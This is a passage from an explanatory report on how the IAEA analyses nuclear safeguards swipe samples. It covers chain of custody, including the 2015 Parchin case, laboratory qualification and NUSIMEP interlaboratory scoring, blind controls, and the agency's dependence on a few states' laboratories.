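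These arrangements give different amounts of protection. If two laboratories search separate cloths from the same duct and both find particles of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, contamination in one laboratory cannot explain the result. A bulk analysis would do little to confirm the finding, because it measures an average that can hide a few such particles. On the available figures, two analyses per sample are still normal, but two independent particle searches may not be.

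GAO did not say that the two laboratories had to be in different countries, and the 2022–2023 programme included no such requirement. The nine particle laboratories and ten bulk laboratories on the 2022 lists make 90 possible pairs, and in nine of these both laboratories belong to the same country. The United States accounts for four of the nine, with one laboratory for particles and four for bulk analysis. In three other pairs, a single organisation would do both analyses.

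Even if the IAEA chose pairs of laboratories at random, nine in ten would involve more than one country or the European Commission. The agency may well avoid the remaining pairs, particularly in sensitive cases. But an accused government cannot assume from the general practice that laboratories in two states examined its samples.

### Checking a result again

Suppose the particle laboratory reports one particle enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA can have the result checked in several ways, each covering a different part of the swipe's journey.

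The quickest check is to measure the same material again. In bulk analysis, the laboratory keeps part of the solution of dissolved ash. The solution is well mixed, so the two measurements should agree unless there was an instrument or analyst error. A second measurement won't reveal foreign uranium that got in while the cloth was being burned, because the stored portion contains that uranium too. In particle analysis, there is no such reserve for a single particle, because the instrument uses up the atoms it measures.

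Opening another cloth from the same duct is a stronger check. The clean laboratory archives samples, and a cloth that has stayed in its bag cannot have picked up anything from the laboratory that examined the first one. But no two cloths carry the same particles. Suppose the dust contains so few particles at 60 per cent that each wipe picks up one on average. If the particles land independently, a second cloth has a 37 per cent chance of carrying none, even if the first result was correct. The chance that three more cloths all miss is about 5 per cent. Finding a second particle therefore strengthens the result much more than failing to find one on a single spare cloth weakens it.

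Spare cloths cannot reveal contamination that occurred before the bags were closed. If an inspector's sleeve carried enriched uranium into the duct, every cloth may have picked it up. The pre-inspection check may expose this, or the IAEA can send other inspectors to sample the duct again. Cooley and colleagues described remeasurement, resampling and asking the operator for more information as normal responses when results do not match a state's declaration.

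### Back to the database

The laboratory uploads its results to a secure database under the code number, and the IAEA matches them to the duct that was swiped. A wrong number at this point would be as serious as a physical swap, because the IAEA could attribute one country's particle to another.

The IAEA built its present kind of database, which uses Oracle, around 2000. Until then it kept the results in Microsoft Access, which lacked Oracle's security features, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged. The new database held the inspection details, the sampling location, the screening results and the measurements from each method. The IAEA could also use it to track the progress of an analysis and compare laboratories' performance, according to Kuhn and Fischer.

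Evaluators compare each result with what they expect from the site, which should expose some errors. If results from a factory that handles only fresh uranium showed plutonium, they would check the record. They would be less likely to notice if someone had swapped samples from two factories that both handle uranium enriched to 4 per cent, though that mistake would do less harm.

### When the state holds the cloth: Parchin, 2015

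All these measures rely on an IAEA inspector wiping the surface. In September 2015, Iranian personnel took the swipes instead at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. The IAEA wanted to know whether Iran had done nuclear weapons-related work there. It had watched one building by satellite for years without being able to enter it.

Yukiya Amano, then Director General, explained the arrangement to the press on 21 September, the day after he visited the building. According to his statement, published by the IAEA, the Iranian side "played a part" by swiping the samples at places of interest to the agency. He said the process took place "under our responsibility and monitoring" and that the IAEA had authenticated the samples through an established procedure. The samples were by then in Vienna, where the agency's own experts were to analyse them.

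His deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, said that video and still cameras recorded the sampling and that GPS tracked it, according to an Associated Press report reproduced by Uskowi on Iran (2015). He said the IAEA had agreed on the sampling points and assessed the risks, colleagues reviewed the inspection process, and the procedure had to be followed strictly, step by step. *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA* (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015) also reports the use of cameras and GPS tracking.

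Amano did not say whether inspectors had been in the room, but Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iranian experts had taken the samples "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", according to The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* likewise described sampling a few days before Amano's visit that inspectors directed without being physically present.

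Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, criticized the sampling arrangement at Parchin. According to the Juneau Empire's *UN agency*, he knew of no other case in which the agency had let a country under investigation for possible weapons work use its own people to take environmental samples. Amano replied that the IAEA had let states' representatives do such tasks before in certain circumstances, but only in ways that did not compromise verification. He considered the work at Parchin consistent with standard practice.

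Both men could be right. A plant's staff might handle a cloth in routine cases, such as sampling inside a hot cell with the operator's manipulators. But Heinonen objected to letting a suspect do it, and Amano could not answer that with a general precedent. He would have needed to cite an earlier weapons investigation with the same arrangement.

Cameras can replace an inspector for some purposes. They can show that a person took a cloth from a sealed bag, wiped the agreed spot and closed the bag again, and GPS can confirm the location. If the video is continuous and the seals are intact, swapping the cloth would be difficult. But an inspector watching a video would find it harder than one on site to judge how firmly someone is pressing, or to notice a smear in a corner that calls for another swipe.

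These weaknesses are more likely to cause a missed particle than a false detection. Iran had no reason to add suspicious uranium to its own samples, and it could hardly have accused inspectors of planting any if its own staff had taken the swipes. Incriminating particles from Parchin would therefore have been strong evidence, but a clean result would have been weaker evidence than one from swipes taken by inspectors.

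It would have been weak in any case, because of earlier work at the site. Amano found no equipment inside the building and saw signs of recent renovation. He had already told the Board that extensive work at the location since early 2012 undermined the agency's ability to verify anything there. A chain of custody begins when someone wipes the surface, so it can't protect against anything the state did to that surface in the previous three years.

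## How does the IAEA know that a laboratory's answer is right?

Even if the chain of custody is perfect, the laboratory may measure the swipe wrongly. The IAEA has no known correct result to compare with the measurement of a real swipe, so it judges laboratories by how well they measure samples of known composition, both before it admits them to the network and afterwards.

### Getting into the network

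The IAEA looks for candidate laboratories through member state support programmes, under which governments give the agency technical help. According to Balsley and colleagues, it wants laboratories that already have the right infrastructure, analytical capabilities and experience. A candidate must then show that it can meet the agency's numerical targets.

*NUSIMEP-8* (Jakopič, Buják and colleagues, 2014) gives targets for bulk analysis. The uncertainty may be no more than 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence for the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, and no more than 10 per cent for the other uranium and plutonium ratios. *NUSIMEP-7* (Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues, 2011) gives similar requirements for particle analysis. A laboratory should report the main uranium ratio to within 1 per cent. It must also measure the rarer isotopes if they make up more than a millionth of the uranium,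 and otherwise give an upper limit.

Candidate laboratories can practise on the same kinds of test sample as members. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs comparison rounds called NUSIMEP, in which laboratories measure either a very dilute solution of uranium and plutonium or tiny uranium particles on graphite discs. A technical meeting at the IAEA in October 2011 encouraged laboratories considering qualification to take part, and one participant in that year's round was already going through qualification. A laboratory that does well must still go through the IAEA's own qualification procedure, but a poor score would show that it isn't ready.

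SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page from Savannah River National Laboratory in the United States, lists five areas in which a laboratory can qualify: environmental samples, nuclear material samples, material characterisation, heavy water, and reference materials with other quality control support. A laboratory may have to qualify separately for each method within an area. Savannah River qualified in February 2016 to measure plutonium with one kind of mass spectrometry, and in 2022 to measure uranium and plutonium by further methods, according to SRNL's *Savannah River National Laboratory Qualified Under Network of Analytical Laboratories* (2023). It also qualified to make reference particles in 2023, but none of these qualifications entitles it to analyse swipes.

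Slow tests help explain why a candidate laboratory usually needs two to five years to qualify. The eighth NUSIMEP round took 18 months, from its announcement in April 2012 to the release of the correct values in October 2013. Sending out the samples took from June 2012 to May 2013, because the organisers had tied the round to another one that involved nuclear transport, and licences and shipping rules differ between countries. In the seventh round, laboratories that locate particles by fission tracks needed extra time because they could not get access to a reactor on schedule. A candidate that misses a target has to find the cause, change its method and measure fresh samples, and two rounds as slow as the eighth would take three years.

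### Blanks and control samples

If a swipe carries 10 billionths of a gram of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, and the cotton and acids add 5 billionths of a gram of natural uranium, bulk analysis will give an average enrichment of 2.9 per cent. An analyst who has measured blanks knows roughly how much natural uranium to subtract.

A laboratory doing particle analysis can't correct for a stray particle by subtraction. One participant in the seventh NUSIMEP round reported "alien particles" on both of its test discs. The organisers checked other discs from the same production batches and found only the uranium they had put there, so they concluded that the contamination had happened in the participant's laboratory. That is probably right, although clean discs from the same batches don't prove that the participant's own discs were clean when they arrived.

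A laboratory's staff know which samples are their own blanks. The IAEA can make a blank blind by sending a clean cloth under an ordinary code number, so the analyst has no reason to take special care with it. It can do the same with a control sample, a cloth carrying particles of known composition. A blind control tests everything the laboratory does with a real swipe, from opening the bag to uploading the result.

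A convincing control is hard to make, however. The test discs in the seventh round were graphite, which nobody would mistake for a swipe, and two participants' estimates of the number of uranium particles on them ranged from more than 50,000 to 170,000. Participants asked for fewer particles, and one wanted them on cotton. An experienced analyst will guess that a cloth with a lot of uranium and hardly any dirt on it is a control. The meeting in October 2011 recommended adding ordinary dust.

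### Reference materials and manufactured particles

A mass spectrometer counts some isotopes slightly more efficiently than others. To correct for this, the analyst first measures a certified reference material, whose composition another institute has established. If the certified ratio is 0.0100 and the instrument gives 0.0101, the analyst lowers later readings by 1 per cent. This measurement cannot be blind, because the analyst needs the certified value to make the correction. To test the correction, the analyst has to measure a different material, since the calibration material is bound to give the right answer.

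Particle analysts would ideally check their instruments with single particles, but for years they had no certified ones. In 2011, when swipe sampling had been a regular safeguards measure for 15 years, Truyens and colleagues called the lack of them a significant drawback.

They made their own test particles by breaking a glass vial of uranium hexafluoride gas in a chamber of moist air. The gas reacted with the water, and solid particles settled on graphite discs. The particles had the right isotopes but varied in size.

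*Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material and Results of the NUSIMEP-9* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) describes a better way to make reference particles. A vibrating nozzle at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, breaks a uranium solution into droplets, which become oxide particles about one micrometre across. If the droplets are equal in size, each particle contains the same amount of uranium. A laboratory can then calculate what fraction of the atoms its instrument detects and the smallest particle it could detect.

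According to the Joint Research Centre's *NUSIMEP-9* (2018), thirty laboratories registered to measure these particles in the ninth NUSIMEP round, for a fee of €600 each. The centre planned to sell the same particles afterwards as a reference material. *Preparation and Certification of the Uranium Oxide Micro Particles IRMM-2329P* (Truyens, Dürr and colleagues, 2020) reports certified values for their isotope ratios and the amount of uranium in each particle. A second material, certified only for isotope ratios, followed in 2021.

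The IAEA also has particles made to order. Savannah River says it is one of three programmes in the world that the agency has qualified to produce them, and that the work took more than six years. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had analysed swipes for the IAEA since 1998 but had to qualify separately as a producer. Brim (2023) reports in *PNNL Qualified to Produce Microparticles for IAEA* that the laboratory began this work in 2017 and delivered its first particles to the IAEA's specifications in 2019.

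An error in a reference material would be worse than an error in one laboratory, because every laboratory that calibrated with the material would be wrong by the same amount and their agreement would look like confirmation. *New Particle Working Standards for NWAL Particle Laboratory Calibration and Quality Control* (Tenner, Naes and colleagues, 2023) describes the tests the IAEA sets for the particles to guard against this. The particles must have the same isotopic composition, apart from a few outliers. Their average must also match both the composition the IAEA ordered and a bulk measurement made with a different type of instrument.

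### A comparison with dissolved uranium

In an interlaboratory comparison, the organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and keeps the correct values secret until they report their results. For the eighth NUSIMEP round, the organisers dissolved reactor fuel containing uranium and plutonium, added natural uranium, and diluted the mixture until each gram held about 10 billionths of a gram of uranium and a hundredth as much plutonium. Twenty-five laboratories registered and 19 reported results, including 10 from the IAEA's network.

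The organisers scored each result in two ways. The z-score compares the laboratory's error with a fixed tolerance:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result and X is the certified value. The tolerance σ comes from the IAEA's targets, and for the main uranium ratio it is 0.5 per cent of X. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, which for that ratio means an error of no more than 1 per cent. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is questionable, and a score beyond 3 is unsatisfactory.

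The zeta-score uses the same limits but compares the error with the uncertainty that the laboratory itself stated:

zeta = (x − X) / √(u² + U²)

In this formula, u is the standard uncertainty of the laboratory's result and U is that of the certified value. A laboratory can get a bad zeta-score by reporting a result far from the certified value or by reporting too small an uncertainty.

The certified ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 was 0.0068092, a little below that of natural uranium. Network laboratory 7881 reported 0.006903, so its error was 0.0000938. The tolerance was 0.005 × 0.0068092, or 0.0000340, and dividing the error by it gives a z-score of 2.76. The laboratory's standard uncertainty was 0.0000335 and that of the certified value was 0.00000285. Together they give a combined uncertainty of 0.0000336, and dividing the error by that gives a zeta-score of 2.79. Both scores fall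 in the "questionable" range.

The two scores can also point in opposite directions, as they did for two other network laboratories:

| Laboratory | Reported ratio | Standard uncertainty | z | zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7881 | 0.006903 | 0.0000335 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| 7884 | 0.006794 | 0.000004 | −0.45 | −3.09 |
| 8036 | 0.00694 | 0.00043 | 3.84 | 0.30 |

Laboratory 7884's result was only 0.2 per cent off, but its stated uncertainty was smaller than that. Laboratory 8036 was off by 1.9 per cent and avoided a bad zeta-score because it had stated a large uncertainty. To stop laboratories from passing this way, the organisers also checked whether each stated uncertainty was within the IAEA's target, and Laboratory 8036's was not.

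All 15 laboratories with a scored result for the main plutonium ratio had satisfactory z-scores. For the main uranium ratio, only 7 of 17 did, and only 4 passed every check. Jakopič and colleagues found this "somewhat surprising" but pointed out that the uranium target was ten times stricter. That explains much of the gap, since 13 of the 17 would have passed with the looser tolerance.

Network membership made little difference. Of the 10 laboratories that the organisers listed as network members, 4 had a satisfactory z-score for the main uranium ratio, compared with 3 of the 7 others. Some of those 10 may not have been swipe laboratories, since the round also included network members that normally measure declared nuclear material. Even so, qualification does not guarantee that a laboratory meets the target every time.

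The least accurate result from a network laboratory was 13 per cent too high, an error that would make uranium at 0.68 per cent appear to be at 0.76 per cent. No inspector would mistake that for weapon-grade uranium, but a 13 per cent error could matter at a plant operating just below its declared limit of 5 per cent.

A more alarming result came from a laboratory outside the network, which reported a ratio of 0.05. As a ratio of atoms, that would mean uranium enriched to nearly 5 per cent, which is typical of reactor fuel. But the laboratory had used a method that measures radioactivity. Uranium-235 decays about six times as fast as uranium-238, so the ratio of their radioactivity is higher than the ratio of their atoms. In this sample it was about 0.04. The laboratory had almost certainly measured the sample reasonably well but reported a ratio of radioactivity when the organisers wanted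 a ratio of atoms.

The organisers also made an error in their chemistry, so they could not check whether the uranium was the same in every ampoule, and they had neither the staff nor the time to repeat the work. They relied instead on measurements of the more concentrated parent solution and on expert participants' having reproduced the certified values. Four laboratories reported almost identical uranium ratios, all about 0.2 per cent below the certified one, so the certified value may have been slightly too high. If so, laboratory 7884 should have received a much better zeta-score. An error that small would not explain the results that were off by several per cent.

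### A comparison with particles

The seventh NUSIMEP round, in 2011, was closer to the work of a swipe laboratory. Each participant received two graphite discs covered with uranium particles, most of them smaller than a micrometre. One disc held particles of a single composition, about 0.9 per cent uranium-235. The other held a mixture of these particles and particles with about 3.3 per cent uranium-235. Participants had to identify the mixed disc and then measure ten particles of each kind on each disc.

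Twenty-four participants registered, and 14 institutes, 7 of them in the network, returned 17 sets of results. The organisers used the same two scores that they later used for the solution. Since a pilot round in 2008, they had halved the tolerance for the main uranium ratio to 0.5 per cent. On the disc with one composition, 8 of the 17 results had satisfactory z-scores for this ratio. On the mixed disc, 7 had satisfactory z-scores for the less enriched particles and 6 for the more enriched ones.

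The type of instrument mattered a good deal. The three laboratories that used large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometers like the one at Seibersdorf were all within 0.7 per cent of the certified ratio on the single-composition disc. Another laboratory, which vaporised the particles with a laser, had an error of only about 0.1 per cent on that disc. But for the less enriched particles on the mixed disc, it reported a ratio three times too high. Its figure lay between the two true ratios, as it would if the laser had hit particles of both kinds together, so that the laboratory could not tell which particle the uranium came from.

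Participants in such rounds know that they are being tested, although they do not know the right answer. Only 11 of the 17 told the organisers that they had followed their usual procedure for such samples, so the scores may show what some laboratories can do with extra care rather than how they perform in routine work. Seven registered participants sent no results. If laboratories in difficulty were more likely to drop out, the scores overstate how well the whole group would have performed.

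The IAEA also runs its own comparisons. In 2025 it said that they take place regularly, cover the main analytical techniques and include laboratories outside the network. It monitors laboratories' performance and includes the results in a yearly assessment of measurement quality. *The Joint Research Centre’s Expertise in Nuclear Safeguards Sample Analysis* (2025) cites the agency's 2023 evaluation of ESPA, a blind IAEA comparison held in 2021.

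### When two laboratories disagree

If the IAEA sends cloths from one kit to two laboratories, it may get two different answers. Simple mistakes are worth ruling out first. Someone may have mistyped a number or used the wrong units, as happened at the laboratory that reported radioactivity. One NUSIMEP participant asked to submit results as a spreadsheet to avoid such mistakes.

For bulk results, the IAEA can then check whether the difference is larger than the two uncertainties allow. Suppose one laboratory reports 4.00 per cent uranium-235 and the other 4.10, with standard uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.04. Dividing the difference by the combined uncertainty, as in a zeta-score, gives 2.2, which is a little too large to attribute comfortably to chance. Each laboratory normally has some dissolved sample left, so they could exchange portions. If both now get 4.00 for one solution and 4.10 for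 the other, the instruments agree, and either the two cloths really differed or one of them picked up uranium during preparation.

Particle results are harder to compare, because two competent laboratories can report different results. If a cloth carries three randomly scattered particles of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and each laboratory receives half of the cloth, there is a 25 per cent chance that all three particles are on the same half. One laboratory would then correctly report highly enriched uranium, and the other would correctly report none.

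Handling and searching add to the differences. Laboratories that use fission tracks had to remove the particles from the NUSIMEP discs first, and the particles they removed did not represent what was on the disc. Laboratories also measure only some of the particles they find. Nikkinen, Sangely and colleagues explain in *The Benefits of LG-SIMS Automated Particle Measurement (APM) Screening Data* that safeguards findings have to take account of the precise measurements of selected particles, and cannot rest on the instrument's quick first scan alone. The scan is still useful in a dispute because it can show the IAEA where to look next, for example at a few signals near 60 per cent that the analyst never followed up.

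The IAEA therefore has to determine how the laboratories' results differ. If two laboratories each measure hundreds of particles from the main population and get different enrichments, at least one has probably made an error. If they agree about the main population but only one has found a rare particle, their results don't contradict each other, and the IAEA needs more evidence.

Comparison rounds test this searching skill less well than they test measurement. In the ninth round, the organisers told participants to measure ten particles from the main population, which made the results easy to score but did not reward finding an odd particle. The experts who met in 2011 had suggested adding a third, much rarer composition to the samples, which would better imitate the problem an inspector cares about.

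### What blind controls can and cannot catch

As an illustration, suppose that a laboratory gets 10 per cent of its samples wrong and that the IAEA sends it 22 blind controls. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times, or about 10 per cent. The IAEA therefore catches at least one error with probability

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

This assumes that the laboratory treats controls like any other sample. If the staff recognise the controls and take enough extra care to cut the error rate on them to 2 per cent, the chance of catching an error falls to 36 per cent, while the error rate on real swipes stays the same.

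Rare errors are much harder to catch. If a laboratory gets 1 per cent of its samples wrong, 22 controls have only a 20 per cent chance of exposing a mistake, and the IAEA would need 230 for a 90 per cent chance. Even 22 a year would take up more than a fifth of the capacity of the large instrument in Karlsruhe and provide no information about any country.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are equally likely in controls and real samples. That is reasonable for errors caused by carelessness, a dirty bench or a badly calibrated instrument, but not for misconduct. If a laboratory's staff altered results only when they believed a swipe came from one particular country, and measured every control honestly, the controls would never expose them, however many the IAEA sent.

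A second laboratory working on another cloth from the same kit has a better chance of exposing a dishonest laboratory, particularly one that has invented a large population of enriched particles that nobody else can find. Hiding a particle is safer. If the dishonest laboratory leaves a single speck of highly enriched uranium out of its report and the second laboratory finds one, the first can reply that its cloth had none. This is plausible because an honest laboratory could quite often say the same truthfully.

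## Which states' laboratories do the work, and how dependent is the IAEA on a few of them?

The IAEA needs at least two suitable laboratories, preferably in different countries, to check one laboratory's result against another's. In August 2025 it counted 26 qualified outside laboratories, in 13 states and the European Commission. The states were Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the 26 do not handle swipe samples, so the total overstates the agency's capacity to look for undeclared activity.

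### Sixteen laboratories for swipes

The IAEA did not divide its 2025 total by type of work, but its programme for 2022–2023 listed what each of the 24 laboratories then in the network did. Sixteen analysed swipes. Of the other eight, two could analyse nuclear material for accounting, one helped to characterise such material, one tested heavy water, and four supplied reference materials or other help with quality control.

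The United Kingdom's two laboratories in the network are UKNNL's site at Preston and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) at Aldermaston (UKNNL, 2026). UKNNL is the national nuclear laboratory and administers British support for IAEA safeguards. On the IAEA's 2022 lists, only AWE of the two analysed swipes, while Preston helped to characterise nuclear material. Germany and Hungary were also in the network but analysed no swipes.

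The 16 swipe laboratories belonged to nine states and the European Commission:

| State or body | Laboratory | Type of owner | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | University of Western Australia | University | Particle |
| Australia | Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation | Civil | Bulk |
| Brazil | Institute of Radiation Protection and Dosimetry | Civil | Bulk |
| China | China Institute of Atomic Energy | State nuclear company | Particle |
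| European Commission | Joint Research Centre, Karlsruhe | Civil | Particle |
| France | Atomic energy commission (CEA) | Civil and military | Both |
| Japan | Japan Atomic Energy Agency | Civil | Both |
| Russia | Laboratory for Microparticle Analysis | Unclear | Particle |
| Russia | Khlopin Radium Institute | State nuclear company | Bulk |
| South Korea | Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | Civil | Both |
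| United Kingdom | Atomic Weapons Establishment | Military | Particle |
| United States | Air Force Technical Applications Center | Military | Particle |
| United States | Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore | Energy Department, including weapons design | Bulk |
| United States | Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest | Energy Department | Bulk |

Ten of the 16 laboratories were in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, partly because these governments had their own reasons to learn to measure tiny traces of uranium and plutonium. The US Air Force laboratory, for instance, belongs to a centre whose main job is to detect other countries' nuclear explosions. Such work helped these laboratories develop their expertise, but it may also lead an accused government to distrust them.

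The laboratories are also much less widely spread than the places inspectors visit. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua. None of the outside laboratories the IAEA counted that year, for swipes or anything else, was in Africa, the Middle East or South Asia.

Only one of the 16 belonged to a university, the University of Western Australia. Microscopy Australia, a national network of research facilities that includes this laboratory, says it is the only university laboratory in the world qualified to analyse environmental samples for the IAEA. The laboratory joined the IAEA network in 2012 and uses a large ion probe, the same type of instrument as Seibersdorf.

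### Slow growth

In early 1997 the IAEA had certified laboratories in only four member states. By January 2022 the network had 24 outside laboratories in 11 states and the Commission. It grew to 25 laboratories in 12 states in 2024 and 26 in 13 states in 2025.

Canada and the Czech Republic joined the network after 2022. In 2022, a Canadian laboratory was qualifying to analyse nuclear material for accounting. If that laboratory is the one that joined, and no existing member left, the network has gained at most one swipe laboratory since 2022.

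Other candidates have taken longer. In early 2022, laboratories in Belgium and the Netherlands were qualifying for nuclear material, and one in Argentina was qualifying for heavy water. Three and a half years later, none of the three countries was on the IAEA's list of states with qualified laboratories. Some candidates may therefore need longer than the usual two to five years, though a laboratory can also give up or lose its government funding.

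The IAEA had hoped to qualify up to three new laboratories for environmental samples in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, Balsley and colleagues wrote that the number of laboratories had grown very little over the previous decade.

Asking existing members to do more is quicker, but the gains can be small. Microscopy Australia's *Microanalysis for International Atomic Energy Agency* (2022) reproduces a letter in which the IAEA thanked the University of Western Australia for offering to double its work from 20 to 40 samples a year. The agency wrote that without such institutions it would struggle to reach safeguards conclusions in time. It considered 20 extra samples important enough to mention, though a letter of appreciation probably includes some flattery.

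### The 20 per cent ceiling

The clean laboratory can analyse at most 20 per cent of environmental samples, and that share falls as inspectors collect more. Twenty per cent of 600 samples is 120. A decade earlier, when inspectors collected about 300 a year, a laboratory able to analyse 120 could have covered 40 per cent of them.

The clean laboratory may not have had exactly that capacity at the time. But the doubling of samples would have made the IAEA more dependent on outside laboratories even if its own laboratory had kept working at the same rate. The clean laboratory would now need two and a half times its present capacity to analyse half of 600 samples.

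Under its 2022–2023 programme, the IAEA used outside laboratories for declared material only for quality assurance and as a backup. If all the outside laboratories stopped work, the agency could still check most of what states had declared, but it would lose at least four-fifths of its capacity to look for anything they had not declared.

### How much does the US Air Force laboratory do?

In 2005, when GAO examined the network, the US Air Force laboratory analysed most of the IAEA's environmental samples. In 2022 it was still the only American laboratory listed for particle analysis. The IAEA's programme lists the laboratories but not their workloads, so the Air Force's current share is uncertain.

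As a rough estimate, if half of the 1,240 subsamples that laboratories analysed in 2024 went for particle analysis, that would be 620. The clean laboratory, at its 20 per cent ceiling, would have taken 124 of them. The Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe could have taken its yearly maximum of about 100, and the University of Western Australia about 40. That would leave about 356 for the other seven laboratories, including the Air Force's.

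If six of those seven took 40 samples a year each, like the Australian university, the Air Force laboratory would have had 116, or 19 per cent of all particle analyses. If the six took 20 each, it would have had 236, or 38 per cent. The Air Force laboratory would have done more than half only if the six averaged fewer than eight.

That seems low for laboratories that went through qualification, but it is not impossible. The clean laboratory and Karlsruhe may also have worked below their limits, which would leave more work for the Air Force laboratory. The Air Force laboratory most likely no longer does a majority of the particle analysis, but it may well still do more than any other outside laboratory.

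As of March 2023, six US Energy Department laboratories and one US armed forces laboratory had qualified for the network, according to Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL). That was more than any other state had. Five of the seven analysed swipe samples, making up nearly a third of the laboratories outside the IAEA that did this work.

Bulk analysis is more concentrated by country than particle analysis, with four of the ten outside bulk laboratories on the 2022 list being American. The nine particle laboratories belonged to eight states and the Commission, so no government could withdraw more than one. But if one of the nine does a third of the work, the IAEA still depends heavily on it.

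### Why a few laboratories do so much

Concentrating some of the work in a few laboratories is sensible because the equipment is expensive. The IAEA estimated that replacing the mass spectrometers, microscopes and other instruments in its clean laboratory would cost about €10 million. One of these, a mass spectrometer for measuring isotopes in bulk samples, would cost about €850,000.

If a laboratory buys such an instrument, uses it only for the IAEA and keeps it for ten years, the instrument alone costs €4,250 per sample at 20 samples a year, or €425 at 200. The laboratory also has to pay for filtered air, chemicals and specialists, and many of these costs are much the same at either volume.

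A laboratory can spread the cost by using its instruments for other work. For example, a university's ion probe can date minerals for geologists between batches of swipes. But other work may bring in dust, which staff have to keep away from the swipes.

Analysts also need practice to learn what dust from different kinds of plant looks like and which odd results come from the instrument. Someone who sees 20 swipes a year will learn this more slowly than someone who sees a few hundred, and may forget some of it between batches.

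Spreading the work would also increase the number of analyses needed to check the laboratories. Sending 22 blind controls a year adds 11 per cent to the work of a laboratory with 200 real samples, but 55 per cent to the work of one with 40. Giving all 16 outside laboratories 22 controls each would take 352 analyses, more than a quarter of the number laboratories performed on real subsamples in 2024.

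These are good reasons not to send five samples a year to each of a hundred laboratories, but much weaker reasons to let one laboratory do half the work. Once a laboratory has enough samples to keep its instruments busy and its analysts in practice, further samples bring smaller savings and leave the IAEA more exposed to that laboratory's mistakes and its government's decisions.

A government could exploit this position without falsifying anything. During an unrelated dispute with the IAEA, it could have its laboratory accept fewer samples or put domestic work ahead of urgent ones. The agency would find it hard to prove that the delay was deliberate. It would also find it hard to object, because the laboratory's work is usually a contribution from that government.

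### Who pays

Governments contribute through member state support programmes. The IAEA described its 2022–2023 programme as covering support tasks that would otherwise be unfunded, and put timely analysis by network laboratories first among its needs from member states in this area. Swipe analysis, a routine part of inspections, therefore depends partly on what governments choose to give.

The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024* reports that the UK contributed over £5 million in money and services between April 2021 and March 2024, or about £1.7 million a year. This supported more than 35 tasks, including routine sample analysis at the two British laboratories, providing expert staff to the IAEA and collecting open-source information, so the analysis of swipes at Aldermaston accounted for only part of the total.

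The United States has helped pay for the new laboratories at Seibersdorf and owns the seven American laboratories in the network. Those seven laboratories' help would be hard to price because the US government built them mainly for its own purposes. The IAEA can use instruments and expertise that it could not have afforded to create, but it has little say over whether the US government maintains them.

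The unfunded part of the IAEA's verification programme grew from €45.7 million for 2018–2019 to €69.1 million for 2022–2023. This shortfall covers much more than laboratories, but it limits what the agency can spend to reduce its dependence on a few states' laboratories.

In January 2026 the IAEA listed 24 support programmes, two more than four years earlier. It wanted some donors to commit to sustained funding for particular areas, such as laboratories, because one-off gifts are poorly suited to running instruments that need staff and spare parts every year. It was also considering a fund or similar arrangement for private companies to support innovation projects. This would make the agency less reliant on governments, but could create a new conflict of interest if the companies ran plants that the IAEA inspects.

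### What if a large contributor left?

If a laboratory that does a share *s* of the work drops out, the others have to increase their combined output by

s / (1 − s)

to replace it. For a laboratory with 5 per cent of the work, the increase is about 5 per cent, which the others might manage without new equipment. For one with 25 per cent it is 33 per cent, and for one with half the work the others would have to double their output.

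If the IAEA lost the capacity to analyse a quarter of the 1,240 subsamples analysed in 2024, it would have to send 310 elsewhere. The University of Western Australia's expansion added 20 samples a year, so the IAEA would need 15 or 16 similar offers to cover the loss. New laboratories could help, but most would take at least two years to qualify.

In the meantime the IAEA would have to choose which samples mattered most. To save capacity for urgent cases, it could postpone routine swipes from well-understood plants, or order only one type of analysis where it would normally order two. But routine swipes are how the agency might first notice a change at a plant it thought it understood, and dropping particle analysis would make a small amount of highly enriched uranium easy to miss.

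A broken instrument is a smaller problem if the laboratory can repair it. In six months without its ion probe, the Australian university would analyse about 20 fewer samples at its usual rate, and Karlsruhe up to 50 fewer. The IAEA could probably send those samples elsewhere. Its 2022–2023 programme gave the temporary loss of one or more laboratories as a reason for wanting extra capacity.

If the United States withdrew all its laboratories, the IAEA would lose five of the 16 outside swipe laboratories on the 2022 list. It would also lose Savannah River and Pacific Northwest, which appear to be two of only three qualified producers of its test particles. The remaining laboratories would have more swipes to analyse and fewer fresh materials for checking their instruments.

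### Russia since 2022

Russia formally remained a member of the network after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The IAEA still counted Russia among the states with qualified laboratories in August 2025 and listed a Russian support programme in January 2026.

A laboratory can remain on the qualified list without receiving any samples, so qualification does not prove that the IAEA still sends samples to Russia, or show how many. Of the two Russian laboratories on the 2022 swipe lists, one did particle analysis and the other did bulk analysis. The IAEA documents that name them do not include recent workloads for either.

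Sanctions could prevent the IAEA from using a willing and fully qualified laboratory, without any decision by Russia or the IAEA. An airline might refuse the package, a bank might block a payment, or a manufacturer might be unable to export a spare part. The ion probe at the University of Western Australia, for example, is French-made, and a laboratory in a sanctioned country could struggle to keep such an instrument running.

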